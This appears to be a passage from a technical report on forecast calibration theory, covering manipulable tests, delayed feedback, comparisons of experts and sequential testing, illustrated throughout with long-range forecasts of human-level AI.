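Dawid proved that the forecaster must assign probability 1 to her average forecast and the observed frequency converging if the tester keeps selecting days forever. This is because each forecast already takes account of everything she knows, so her future errors look to her like the results of fair bets. She expects the gains and losses to cancel out in the long run.

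The theorem concerns only her own beliefs, so it doesn't guarantee that her forecasts will match the weather. Suppose that each day she names a temperature and thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it. After several years, 80% of the maximums have been above the temperatures she named. An ordinary person would conclude that she guesses too low. But by her own probabilities each day was a separate toss of a fair coin, so she has no reason to change her method, and Dawid shows that correcting her forecasts in light of the record would make her incoherent. He considered this a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster would be so sure of her own calibration.

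Dawid also describes a simple rule that looks calibrated in nearly all circumstances. After *r* rainy days out of *n*, the rule gives a probability of (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for rain the next day. If the frequency of rain settles to a fixed value, the forecasts settle to the same value. If rainy and dry days alternate, the forecasts approach 50% and pass a calibration test. A tester who selected only the days after rain would find them miscalibrated, because it never rains on those days.

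The theorem depends on the forecaster learning each outcome before she makes the next forecast, which is impossible for forecasts about 2042 made every year from 2026.

### Why the forecaster has to randomise

Dawid left open whether some set of coherent beliefs might be calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that there is none. He let the chance of rain depend on the forecast, using a rule that never makes the two equal. For example, the chance of rain might be 80% whenever the forecaster says 30%. It will then rain on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast, and every other value the forecaster uses repeatedly will be miscalibrated in a similar way.

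In a simpler version of the rule, it rains exactly when her forecast is below 50%. Rain follows every forecast below 50% and a dry day follows every other forecast, so she always misses by at least 50 percentage points. Her average calibration error can therefore never fall below 0.5, however many days she forecasts. Forecasts of accidents can fail in a similar way if a high stated risk makes people careful enough to prevent the accident and a low one makes them careless.

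To play this trick, the adversary has to know which side of 50% her forecast will be on, which he can work out if she computes her forecasts from past outcomes by a fixed formula. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that she can prevent this by choosing her forecasts partly at random. Suppose she tosses a coin to decide between 49% and 51%. Even if the adversary knows she does this, he doesn't know how the coin will land, so he can't arrange for rain after one forecast and sunshine after the other. He can still make it rain every day, but then she will raise both numbers.

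Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster who randomises suitably can make her average calibration error shrink towards zero on every sequence of outcomes. Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that many journals rejected their paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The paper was published seven years after the technical report.

### Hart's proof

Hart found a short proof in 1995. As an example, suppose *T* = 1,000 days and the forecaster can use only ten values: 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%.

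In an easier version of the game, the adversary has to announce his strategy beforehand. The strategy may include random choices, and he doesn't have to reveal how those will turn out. Each day the forecaster can calculate the chance of rain from his strategy and everything that has happened so far, then state the nearest of her ten values. Her forecast is then at most 5 percentage points from the true chance.

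Luck adds some further error. If she uses a value on *n* days, the number of rainy days among them will typically differ from the expected number by at most ½√*n*. Added up over her ten values, this is largest when she uses each of them equally often, on 100 days. It then comes to at most ½√100 = 5 days for each value and 50 days altogether, which is 5% of the 1,000. Rounding and luck together give an expected average error of at most 0.10. With *N* allowed values in place of ten, the same calculation gives

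1/(2*N*) + ½√(*N*/*T*)

which equals 1/*N* when *T* = *N*³.

In the real game the forecaster doesn't know the adversary's strategy. But there are only finitely many days, forecasts and outcomes, and both players may randomise, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies. If she can keep the expected error to 0.10 whenever she knows his randomised strategy, then she has a single randomised strategy that keeps it to 0.10 against all of his. This step is valid only because the game meets those two conditions. Hart notes that it looks like an elementary mistake in logic: every child has a mother, but it doesn't follow that one woman is the mother of all children.

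The proof shows that a good strategy exists but doesn't construct one, though others have since done so. The strategy has to work against every adversary, so it can't rely on any knowledge of the weather.

### How quickly the error falls

Hart's argument gives the classical guarantee of a total calibration error of about *T*^(2/3) after *T* rounds, or about 1/*T*^(1/3) per round. Ignoring constants, the per-round bound is 0.32 after 30 rounds, 0.10 after 1,000 and 0.01 after a million.

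A guarantee that the average error is at most 0.32 is very weak. A forecaster who always says 70% would meet it even if the events happened only 38% of the time, and one who always says 50% can never have an error above 0.5. A forecaster with 30 AI questions resolving each year would need about 33 years to reach 1,000.

Calibration is easier on ordinary questions than against an adversary, because nobody is choosing the outcomes to make the forecaster wrong. Marx and Kuleshov (2024) make this point about weather in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences*, noting that nature is probably not adversarial. If a person says 50% before each of 30 tosses of a fair coin, the expected gap between that forecast and the fraction of heads is only about 0.07.

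When the outcomes are coin tosses, no forecaster can avoid a total error of order √*T*. For many years mathematicians knew only that the best possible guarantee lay between √*T* and *T*^(2/3). Qiao and Valiant raised the lower bound to *T*^0.528 in 2021. Dagan and colleagues then raised it to *T*^0.54389 and showed that even an oblivious adversary can force an error of that size. They also improved the upper bound for the first time, to *T*^(2/3 − ε), where ε is a small positive constant they do not specify.

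| Result | Total error | Average at *T* = 30 | Average at *T* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical guarantee | at most *T*^(2/3) | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Unavoidable error, 2021 | at least *T*^0.528 | 0.20 | 0.038 |
| Unavoidable error, 2024 | at least *T*^0.54389 | 0.21 | 0.043 |
| Smooth calibration, 2026 | of order *T*^0.5 | 0.18 | 0.032 |

These figures all leave out constants, so they show how fast each bound shrinks but not how large the error will be in a real set of 30 questions.

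Dagan and colleagues got their improvement by studying a two-player game on a row of cells. The first player points at an empty cell, and the second places a plus or a minus sign in it. Before placing the sign, the second player may remove any minus signs to the left of the cell and any plus signs to the right. The second player tries to leave as few signs as possible at the end. In the forecasting method built on this game, each cell corresponds to a range of probabilities, and each sign to the direction of an error that the forecaster still has to cancel.

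She can cancel these errors by stating a probability she knows to be wrong. Suppose it has rained too rarely after her forecasts of 30%, and she calculates a 60% chance of rain tomorrow. Under this method, she can forecast 30% again so that the likely rain makes up the shortfall. This improves her calibration but worsens her expected Brier score by (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09 compared with forecasting 60%. This is one reason to judge forecasters by a proper score and use calibration only as a diagnosis.

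The 2024 result relied on the minimax theorem, so it did not provide a usable procedure. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) provides one. The procedure's running time grows slightly faster than *T*^3.5, so 1,000 rounds take tens of billions of steps.

### Smoother measures and more outcomes

The usual calibration error suffers from the same grouping problem as Murphy's decomposition. If half the events happen and a forecaster says 50% every time, her error is zero, but if she writes 50.01%, 50.02%, 50.03% and so on, her average error jumps to about 0.5. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, study a measure that treats nearby forecasts as nearly the same. It is the largest value of

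Σ *f*(*p*) × (*y* − *p*)

where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and *f* is any weighting function between −1 and 1 whose value never changes by more than *p* does. Small changes to the forecasts then make only small changes to the error.

Earlier work had shown that a forecaster can keep this smooth error to about √*T*, but the best known lower limit was only *T*^(1/3). An adversary who tosses fair coins can't force an error of √*T*, because she can offset past errors by forecasting slightly above or below 50%. Ji and Gu's adversary instead raises the chance of further rain whenever there has been more rain than she forecast. To bring her total back into balance, she then has to forecast above this raised chance, which is far enough from 50% to count in the smooth measure. Ji and Gu prove that every forecaster has an expected total error of at least (9/155)√*T*, so √*T* is the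 right order of growth. The constants still matter, since at *T* = 1,000 this minimum is an average of only 0.002, far below the 0.032 in the table.

Calibration is harder to guarantee for forecasts of dates than for yes-or-no forecasts. A forecaster can spread her probability over twenty possible years in vastly more ways than she can pick one number between 0% and 100%. In *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, Peng (2025) reports that all earlier methods needed a number of rounds that grew exponentially with the number of possible outcomes (here, years). For a fixed accuracy, Peng's method needs a number of rounds that grows only as a power of the number of outcomes, but that power rises steeply as the required error falls. Peng also proves that part of this increase is unavoidable.

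An organiser can use a weaker test, which requires only that the right share of events arrive by each stated date, such as a tenth by the 10% date. Marx and Kuleshov's method guarantees that the error in those shares shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*, where *T* is the number of rounds, for any sequence of outcomes. When the forecasts are of arrival dates, though, each round is a separate event, and the arrival of human-level AI is only one such event.

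### Passing a test without knowledge

A long record of calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has any information, since the guarantees hold even for one who has none. A forecaster using Peng's method keeps several running averages of how often each outcome has occurred, over recent periods of different lengths, and each day states one of them chosen at random. Anyone who can keep a tally of past outcomes and has enough rounds could pass a calibration test this way, knowing nothing else about what they are forecasting.

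Testing calibration on more groups of days doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra report a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra about rules for selecting days, such as "every day after two dry ones". For any list of such rules, even one that includes every rule a computer program could apply, some randomised method is calibrated in the long run on the days each rule selects, again without any knowledge of the process.

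In 2003 Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that passes or fails a forecaster based on a finite series of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose such a test has at least a 95% chance of passing someone who states the true probabilities, whatever process generates the outcomes. Then someone who knows nothing about the process can use a randomised method that also has at least a 95% chance of passing, on every sequence of outcomes.

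The proof resembles Hart's. If an ignorant forecaster were told the process that would produce the outcomes, she could pass the test by stating its probabilities, because the test passes true forecasts. A minimax theorem then shows that she can pass without being told the process. According to Foster and Vohra, keeping the test secret doesn't stop her either, because she can treat an unknown test as a random mixture of known ones, which is itself a test of the same kind.

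Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, call a test manipulable if an ignorant expert can pass it in this way, and they illustrate the harm with a contract. A tester rewards any expert who submits a theory, but the expert pays a larger fine if the test later rejects it. The fine should deter people who know nothing. But if the test is manipulable, an ignorant expert is almost certain to pass, so she accepts the contract as readily as an informed one, even though her forecasts may be far from the true probabilities.

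They also constructed a test that no ignorant expert can be sure of passing. Before the first outcome, the expert must submit a complete theory, which gives a probability for the next event after every possible history, including those that never happen. The tester has a fixed list of sequences that comes arbitrarily close to every possible sequence. Around each sequence on the list, the tester marks out a region so narrow that the expert's own theory gives the outcomes very little chance of falling in it. The tester rejects the theory if the outcomes keep falling in such regions however narrow they are made. A true theory passes with probability 1, but any method of picking theories at random is certain to fail on some sequences.

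This shows that some tests can't be manipulated, but it would not help the adviser much. Olszewski and Sandroni concede that an ignorant expert can still pass with probability close to 1 under every process on any finite list the tester has in mind. Also, people who forecast AI publish a few probabilities or a curve of dates, which is far from a complete theory.

### Comparing rival experts

A more practical reply is to test experts against each other. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019), in *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, describe two earlier proposals. In one, Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare two experts by their likelihood ratio, which is the Bayes factor used earlier to compare two timelines. If dry and rainy days alternate for ten days, an expert who always says 50% gives the actual outcomes a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. An expert who says 10% before dry days and 90% before rainy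 ones gives them 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The ratio is 357 to 1 in favour of the second expert, even though only the first is calibrated.

Feinberg and Stewart proposed cross-calibration, in which the tester checks how often the event happened for each combination of forecasts, such as all the days on which expert A said 50% and expert B said 0%. If rainy and dry days alternate and B forecasts each one correctly, it never rains on the days in that group, so A fails and B passes. They proved that an expert who states the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the others do. When such an expert takes part, an ignorant one has a chance of passing only under a set of processes that is small in a technical sense.

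That last guarantee requires at least one informed expert. When all the experts are ignorant in the same way, comparing them can at most identify the best of a poor group. Meteorologists can be fairly sure that some of them know about tomorrow's rain, but the adviser still wants to find out whether anyone can forecast the arrival of human-level AI sixteen years ahead.

Another reply is that the method Sandroni's theorem proves to exist may take too much computing power to carry out. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra constructed a test that an ignorant forecaster could reliably pass only by solving problems thought to be too hard for any realistic computer. This limits what the general theorem implies in practice, but an ignorant forecaster can still pass ordinary calibration tests, because Zhang's and Peng's methods for doing so are both practical to run.

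Proper scores are harder to fool than calibration tests because they also reward discrimination. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) combine the last two terms of Murphy's decomposition into one, which they call refinement and which is lower when the forecasts discriminate better. They argue that expertise shows in refinement. The ignorant forecaster can drive her miscalibration to zero, but if the outcome alternates from day to day, always forecasting 50% gives her a refinement score of 0.25, while an expert who has spotted the pattern gets 0.

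The adviser still has to compare the forecaster's score with others' scores on the same questions, and he should check who published first. Foster and Hart showed in 2023 that a person with no knowledge of her own can match or beat an expert whose forecasts she can see. Whenever the expert says 90%, she states how often the event happened on previous occasions when the expert said 90%. In the long run, this keeps the expert's information and corrects the expert's miscalibration, so her good score shows only that she copied a well-informed expert.

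### What calibration still guarantees

Calibration is useful to people who make many decisions. An official might take whatever action would be best if the stated probability were true. After many rounds, she can ask whether some other fixed action would have served her better across all the rounds when the forecast was, say, 30%. Foster and Hart (2026) prove that if the forecasts are calibrated, her average loss from not having switched shrinks to zero. Their result holds for every bounded way of valuing outcomes, so people with different priorities can use the same forecasts. It holds even if the forecaster knew nothing about the subject, although the official would usually do better with more informative forecasts.

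Like the umbrella rule, this result depends on repetition, so it does not guarantee anything about a single decision, such as how to prepare for human-level AI by 2042.

### One forecast about AGI

A forecaster's calibration on many short questions therefore does not show that her 50% forecast for AGI by 2042 is reasonable. Suppose she adds that forecast to a record of 999 short questions. However the long question resolves, it can add at most 1 to her total calibration error, and so at most 0.001 to her average. Her calibration would look almost the same if she had forecast 5% or 95%.

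The accuracy of her earlier 50% forecasts as a group also doesn't show that her 50% forecast about AGI is close to the true probability. Every one of the earlier forecasts could have been far from the true probability for its event, as when someone always forecasts 50% for something that happens every other day.

Multicalibration would be more useful if the adviser could find a group of resolved questions that resembled this one. Few sixteen-year forecasts have been about technologies that did not yet exist, and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether AGI belonged in that group. If the group contained only one question, checking calibration would just mean checking whether the event happened.

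Foster and Vohra point out that calibration guarantees only that, after enough time, the forecasts will agree with the outcomes observed so far. Agreement with future outcomes is a stronger property, which they call merging, and no finite or countable list of calibration checks ensures it.

The forecaster probably isn't running a randomised algorithm designed to pass tests. If she reached her short-range answers by thinking about AI, and they were calibrated and more informative than her rivals' answers to the same questions, she most likely understands something about AI progress over a year or two. The adviser can therefore reasonably give her 2042 forecast more weight, although none of these theorems shows that skill over two years carries over to sixteen.

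A bad record is easier to interpret. If a person with no knowledge can become calibrated by keeping a tally and adjusting to it, a forecaster who is still badly miscalibrated after 1,000 resolved questions has ignored her own results. That conclusion is unsafe after only 30 questions, because the classical guarantee still allows an average error of 0.32.

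## Theory: what late and related outcomes do to learning and testing

The calibration methods in the previous section work by correcting past errors, so they need each outcome before the next forecast. If a forecaster estimates every month what AI will be able to do in ten years, she will have made 120 forecasts before she learns whether the first was right. Researchers call this delayed feedback. It slows learning and makes forecasters harder to test, because forecasts about overlapping periods tend to succeed or fail together.

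### Running copies in rotation

If every outcome arrives after the same number of rounds, *d*, the forecaster can run *d* separate copies of a calibration method in rotation. With monthly forecasts and a three-month horizon, one copy forecasts in January, April, July and October, another in February, May, August and November, and a third in the remaining months. Each copy then receives the outcome of its previous forecast before it makes the next one.

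Over *T* rounds each copy makes *T*/*d* forecasts, and the classical guarantee limits its total calibration error to about (*T*/*d*)^(2/3). Errors from different copies may cancel, but together they can't exceed their sum, so the total error is at most about

*d* × (*T*/*d*)^(2/3) = *d*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3)

Dividing by *T* gives an average of (*d*/*T*)^(1/3). A forecaster without delay could guarantee the same average after only *T*/*d* rounds. Here are the results for 30 years of monthly forecasts (*T* = 360), again leaving out constants.

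| Horizon | Forecasts per copy | Average bound after 30 years | Years needed for a bound of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 360 | 0.14 | 83 |
| 3 months | 120 | 0.20 | 250 |
| 1 year | 30 | 0.32 | 1,000 |
| 10 years | 3 | 0.69 | 10,000 |

With a ten-year horizon, each copy gets three outcomes, the last arriving only after the 30 years are over. The bound of 0.69 is not useful, since always forecasting 50% already guarantees 0.5.

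No method can avoid all of this loss. Suppose an adversary tosses one fair coin per decade and uses it to settle all 120 questions asked in that decade. The forecaster learns nothing about a coin until she has answered every question that depends on it, so 50% is the best forecast throughout. Over three decades, her expected average calibration error is 0.25. If the adversary tossed a separate coin for each of the 360 questions, the error would be about 0.02.

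Delay also postpones simpler corrections. Ding and colleagues corrected one team's weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, which had been too low and too narrow. Their method raises a forecast quantile a little when the outcome exceeds it and lowers it a little otherwise. The corrected one-week-ahead forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated. A team making monthly forecasts ten years ahead would issue 120 forecasts with the same bias before it could make its first correction.

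### Delays that vary

In practice, delays differ between questions and nobody knows them in advance. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, give the example of a doctor who estimates each patient's chance of having a disease but learns whether the patient has it only at a follow-up visit, the timing of which varies between patients. They believe they are the first to study multicalibration (calibration within many groups of cases) under such delays.

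Their method uses a fixed set of tests for bias. Each test gives every forecast a weight, which may depend on the stated probability and on facts about the case, and adds up

Σ weight × (*y* − *p*)

where *p* is the forecast and *y* the outcome, as before. A large total means that the forecasts were too low where the weights are positive, or too high where they are negative. In each round, a learning algorithm combines the tests into one that picks up the biases found so far. Suppose this combined test shows that forecasts near 30% have been too low and forecasts near 70% too high. The forecaster then states a probability in between, at which the test shows no bias in either direction, so neither outcome can add to its total. If no single probability has this property, she chooses at random between two neighbouring ones.

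Late outcomes do not stop this procedure. They leave the combined test somewhat out of date, but the learning algorithm can still supply one in every round and update it as answers come in. Using an existing algorithm for delayed learning, Farina and Perdomo obtain a total error of order

√(*T* + total delay)

where the total delay is the sum of the waiting times for all *T* outcomes. For 360 monthly forecasts with a ten-year horizon, it is 360 × 120 = 43,200 months. Without constants, the average bound is then √43,560/360 = 0.58, and it would take about a thousand years to reach 0.10. The tests here are less strict than the usual calibration error, so these figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

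Farina and Perdomo assume nothing about how the outcomes or the delays arise, so an adversary may choose both. But the set of tests must be fixed in advance, and the bound above applies when each test is a weighted sum of given features, with limits on the weights.

The total delay must also grow more slowly than *T*², which excludes a common kind of AI forecast. A forecaster might update her probability of human-level AI by the end of 2042 every month until then. Unless human-level AI arrives early, all her forecasts resolve together at the end. The total delay is then about *T*²/2, and the average bound stays near 0.7 however long the series is.

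### Delays without limit

Delays can also keep growing. In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) wanted to predict the results of computations too large to run by learning from smaller ones. Their forecaster always has to predict computations much larger than any whose results she has seen, so the wait for answers has no upper limit.

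A coin game shows what goes wrong. The forecaster predicts one toss of a fair coin in the first round, a second toss in each of the next 10 rounds, a third in each of the next 100, and so on. She learns each result only after making all her predictions about that toss. The best forecast is always 50%. The Brier score is used to compare this forecast with that of a gambler who always says heads is certain.

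| Toss | Rounds | Result | Total penalty for "50%" | Total penalty for "certainly heads" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | Tails | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | Tails | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | Heads | 250 | 0 |
| All | 1,111 | | 277.75 | 111 |

The gambler was wrong about three of the four tosses but has well under half the penalty, because the last toss settled nine-tenths of the rounds. If the fifth toss comes up tails, he will fall far behind again.

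In most learning theory, a method is good if its average regret shrinks to zero. Regret is the method's total penalty minus that of the best forecaster in some pool. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no method can achieve this in the coin game if the pool contains one gambler who always predicts heads and another who always predicts tails. After each toss, one of them will be ahead of the method by at least 15% of the largest possible penalty, unless the method leaned towards the correct result. No method can lean the right way on every toss of a fair coin. Rankings of forecasters on AI questions could swing in the same way if the general pace of progress settled hundreds of those questions at once.

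Garrabrant and colleagues reject the fix of reducing the weight of later rounds so that each toss counts about equally. Their reason is that the right weights depend on how fast the clusters grow, so any weights chosen beforehand would fail in an environment where the clusters grow faster.

They instead compare forecasters only on a sparse, independent subsequence of rounds. After choosing one round, they wait for its outcome before choosing another, so each forecast they compare was made after the previous one had resolved. In the coin game, this leaves one round per toss. Over the four tosses in the table, the gambler's penalty is 3 and the penalty for always saying 50% is 1.

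Their algorithm, EvOp, compares every pair of forecasters in a pool this way, using only rounds on which the two disagree by more than a set amount. It then follows the forecaster who does least badly in their worst comparison with a rival. Each comparison slightly favours the forecaster under review, so that a rival who takes longer to get ahead has to win by more. If a forecaster in the pool states the true probabilities for a series of questions that all eventually resolve, EvOp's penalties on that series approach that forecaster's.

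This guarantee applies only if a forecaster in the pool states the true probabilities, and nobody knows whether any AI forecaster does. Learning is also extremely slow. In the coin game, ten usable comparisons take more than a billion rounds, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe their general bounds on speed as "very, very weak". For monthly forecasts with a ten-year horizon, an independent subsequence contains three forecasts in 30 years.

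### Feedback that arrives in time

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays $1 once the statement is proved. The method sets prices so that no trader using a reasonably fast algorithm can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

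Such a market can learn some patterns despite long delays. Suppose a program quickly generates true statements, each of which takes far longer to prove than the one before. Eventually the market gives every new statement a probability near 100%, long before its proof arrives. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare this to how G. H. Hardy could learn to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough earlier ones. A forecaster might similarly learn about long-range AI questions from those that have already resolved, provided later questions follow the same pattern.

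The guarantee of calibration is weaker. If the market repeatedly gives about 80% to statements in some series, and the share that are true converges, it converges to about 80%. But when the answers come in ever larger clusters, as in the coin game, the share may never converge. In an example from *Logical Induction*, every statement in a cluster depends on whether the same remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute those digits should say 50% each time, yet after a billion statements in a row have turned out true, the reasoner's record will look badly calibrated. In such cases, the observed frequency is only guaranteed to keep returning close to the stated probability, and it may be far from it in between.

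A stronger result holds when feedback arrives in time. If a fast algorithm can work out whether each statement in a selection is true before the market has to assign a probability to the next one, the average difference between the market's probabilities and the truth shrinks to zero over that selection. The condition is much like the one for Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor's independent subsequences, and *Logical Induction* suggests that this may be the best one can hope for.

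These theorems describe infinite series of forecasts, so a method could satisfy them and still be wrong about its first million questions. They set no useful limit on how long learning takes and, like the earlier guarantees, cannot be used to judge a single forecast.

### How many questions a comparison needs

The adviser may only want to know whether one forecaster is better than another, which doesn't require a guarantee against every adversary. He can use statistics to work out how many resolved questions he needs for that comparison.

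Suppose the forecaster says 72% for events that happen 72% of the time, while a rival always says 50%. In the long run, her Brier score will average 0.20 and his will average 0.25. On any single question, she beats him by 0.17 if the event happens and loses by 0.27 if it doesn't, so the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

With *n* independent questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.2/√*n*. The usual standard for a study is a 5% risk of a false alarm when the forecasters are equally good and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. To meet it, the true difference of 0.05 has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, so

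*n* = (2.8 × 0.2/0.05)² ≈ 125

Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the adviser could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.10, twice the forecaster's real advantage.

### Related questions contain less information

The figure of 125 assumes that the score differences are independent. If each pair of questions has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times as large as it would be for independent questions. The effective sample size, which is the number of independent questions that would give equally precise results, is therefore

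*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Suppose a tournament has 38 resolved AI questions and *r* = 0.3. Together they contain about as much information as three independent questions (38/12.1). With a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest difference the adviser could reliably detect would be about 0.32, which is more than the gap between perfect forecasts and always saying 50%.

Adding questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.3 the limit is 3.3. Even at *r* = 0.01 it is 100, so no number of correlated questions could match 125 independent ones.

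*r* depends on which forecasters the adviser is comparing. If one expects fast AI progress in general and the other expects slow progress, the actual pace will determine most of their score differences, so *r* will be high. If they agree about the general pace but disagree about particular companies, laws and benchmarks, *r* may be much lower.

A hundred questions with a pairwise correlation of 0.3 give about as much information as three independent ones. If they are split evenly across ten unrelated subjects, and correlated at 0.3 only within each subject, they give about as much as 27. An organiser who wants to test forecasters should look for questions that depend on different causes before adding more that depend on the same cause.

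### Questions that resolve early

Outcomes that have not arrived reduce the sample further. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) studies algorithms that learn from examples whose answers arrive late or don't arrive within a fixed observation period. If the learner already knows how likely each answer is when the outcome is missing, the effective number of examples is roughly proportional to the share of answers that arrive in time. For example, if 30% of 200 questions have resolved by 2028, the full set is worth about as much as 60 resolved questions.

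A missing answer can be informative. In one of Gaikwad's examples, if a patient's test result has not crossed a threshold after three months, it is less likely to do so later. But the answers that do arrive in time can be a biased sample, and this is a serious danger for AI forecasts. A question such as "Will this happen by the end of 2035?" can resolve yes as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline.

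Suppose there are 200 such questions, each with a true probability of 50%, and 30 of the events have happened by 2028. All 30 resolved questions have the answer yes. On those questions, somebody who said 90% every time has a Brier score of 0.01, while somebody who correctly said 50% has 0.25. If 100 of the 200 events have happened by the end of 2035, the person who said 90% will score 0.41 over the full set, and the person who said 50% will still score 0.25. The adviser can avoid this bias by selecting questions by their due date, regardless of when they resolved, or by asking for a full curve of dates for each event and using the scores for censored forecasts described earlier.

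### Overlapping forecasts

When the same people forecast every month, some of the correlation comes from the overlap between their forecasts. Two ten-year forecasts made a month apart cover almost the same future, so one surprise can worsen both scores. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a widely used test for comparing such forecasts. It divides the average score difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between differences close together in time.

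For a horizon of *h* rounds, an analyst would normally allow for correlation between forecasts up to *h* − 1 rounds apart. If *c*₀ is the variance of the score differences and *c*ₖ the covariance between differences *k* rounds apart, the variance of the average over *T* rounds is about

(*c*₀ + 2*c*₁ + 2*c*₂ + … + 2*c*ₕ₋₁)/*T*

Suppose the correlation falls linearly from 1 for a forecast with itself to 0 for forecasts ten years apart. With monthly forecasts, the sum in brackets is 120 times *c*₀, so 360 forecasts carry about as much information as three independent ones. That matches the three outcomes each copy received in the rotation.

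The analyst also has to estimate 119 covariances from data that contain only about three separate decades. Henzi and Ziegel (2021) point out in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* that tests of this kind are valid only for large samples, and that the choice of variance estimator can affect them dramatically. These tests are more useful for short horizons. By 2028, two years of monthly forecasts with a three-month horizon would be equivalent to about eight independent forecasts, under the same assumption about correlation.

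### Testing while outcomes are still arriving

Most tests also require the analyst to fix the sample size in advance. An analyst who checks the results every few months and stops as soon as he finds a significant difference is more likely to get a false alarm. Henzi and Ziegel simulated 600 forecasts by two equally good forecasters and applied a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time. When the analyst could also stop after 150, 300 or 450 forecasts, the rate rose to 12%.

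Their solution uses e-values, which are the results of bets against the hypothesis being tested. Suppose an established forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and a challenger gives it 30%. The hypothesis is that the established forecaster is at least as good as the challenger. Under the Brier score, this is true if the event's real probability is at most 20%, halfway between the two forecasts. An observer who thinks the challenger is right bets $1, which is multiplied by 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 if the event happens and by 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 if it does not. If the real probability is 20%, the bet breaks even on average, because 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. If the probability is lower, the bet loses money on average.

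The observer bets all his money again on each new question. If the hypothesis is true every time, the chance that he will ever have $20 is at most 1 in 20. He can therefore look at the results as often as he likes and reject the hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as he reaches $20. If the challenger's 30% is correct, the observer's money typically grows by just under 3% per question, so reaching $20 takes about 106 questions like this one.

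When outcomes are delayed, the observer cannot reinvest in this way, because he has to place the next bet before the previous one is settled. Henzi and Ziegel divide the forecasts into *h* interleaved series, multiply the results within each series and average over the series, much like the rotation of calibration methods. Monthly forecasts with a ten-year horizon give 120 series of three bets each over 30 years. Even if every event happened, each series would turn $1 into 1.5³ = $3.38, so at these stakes the observer could not reach $20 in that time.

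He also can't withdraw bets he has already placed. When he wants to stop, some outcomes will still be pending, and the result has to stay above $20 however they turn out. In this example, each pending bet could multiply the money in its series by 0.875, so he needs 20/0.875 = $22.86 before he can safely stop.

Henzi and Ziegel applied their method to about five years of rain forecasts for each of four European airports. At Brussels, two methods of forecasting one day ahead differed by 0.011 in average Brier score, and the bets turned $1 into more than $100. For another pair of methods, forecasting five days ahead, a difference of 0.010 produced only about $17, short of the $20 needed. The Diebold–Mariano test gave much stronger evidence of a difference for the second pair, with a *p*-value of 0.0002. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, both tests lost power as the horizon grew, but the e-value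 test lost more.

In return, the e-values do not require large samples or assumptions about how the outcomes arise. However, they test a different claim from the Diebold–Mariano test, which concerns average performance. Henzi and Ziegel's hypothesis is that the established forecaster is at least as good on every occasion, so rejecting it shows only that the challenger was better on some occasions. Choe and Ramdas (2021) used related methods in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* to compare forecasts of events a fixed number of rounds ahead.

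*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies e-values to the calibration of a single forecaster. Suppose she publishes a probability distribution for spending on AI in ten years. Once the true figure is known, *z* is the probability she had given to that figure or anything lower. If she is calibrated, *z* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An observer who suspects that her forecasts are too low can take a bet that multiplies his money by 2*z*, which averages 1 if she is calibrated. If every outcome came in at her 90% point, $1 would grow to more than $20 after six settled bets in a row.

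Arnold and colleagues also adapt the definition of calibration to delay. At a horizon of *h* rounds, *z* must be equally likely to take any value given the earlier values she already knew when she made the forecast. The definition does not restrict how values less than *h* rounds apart depend on one another. A calibrated forecaster could therefore make 120 monthly forecasts of AI spending ten years ahead and have them all turn out too low because of one unexpected boom. An analyst who counted them as 120 separate failures would greatly overstate the evidence against her.

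## Historical records: long-range forecasts whose dates have passed

In 2019, Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on whether anyone has successfully forecast ten or twenty years ahead. He wrote the review for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that uses such forecasts when it chooses grants. He found only a few studies that had checked large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and all had serious flaws. He decided that grading old forecasts himself wouldn't be worth the effort, and commissioned a new study from researchers whose earlier work had been unusually transparent. Their results were hard to learn from too, partly because the researchers treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen in about a given year, whatever the forecaster had meant.

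### Why most old forecasts can't be scored

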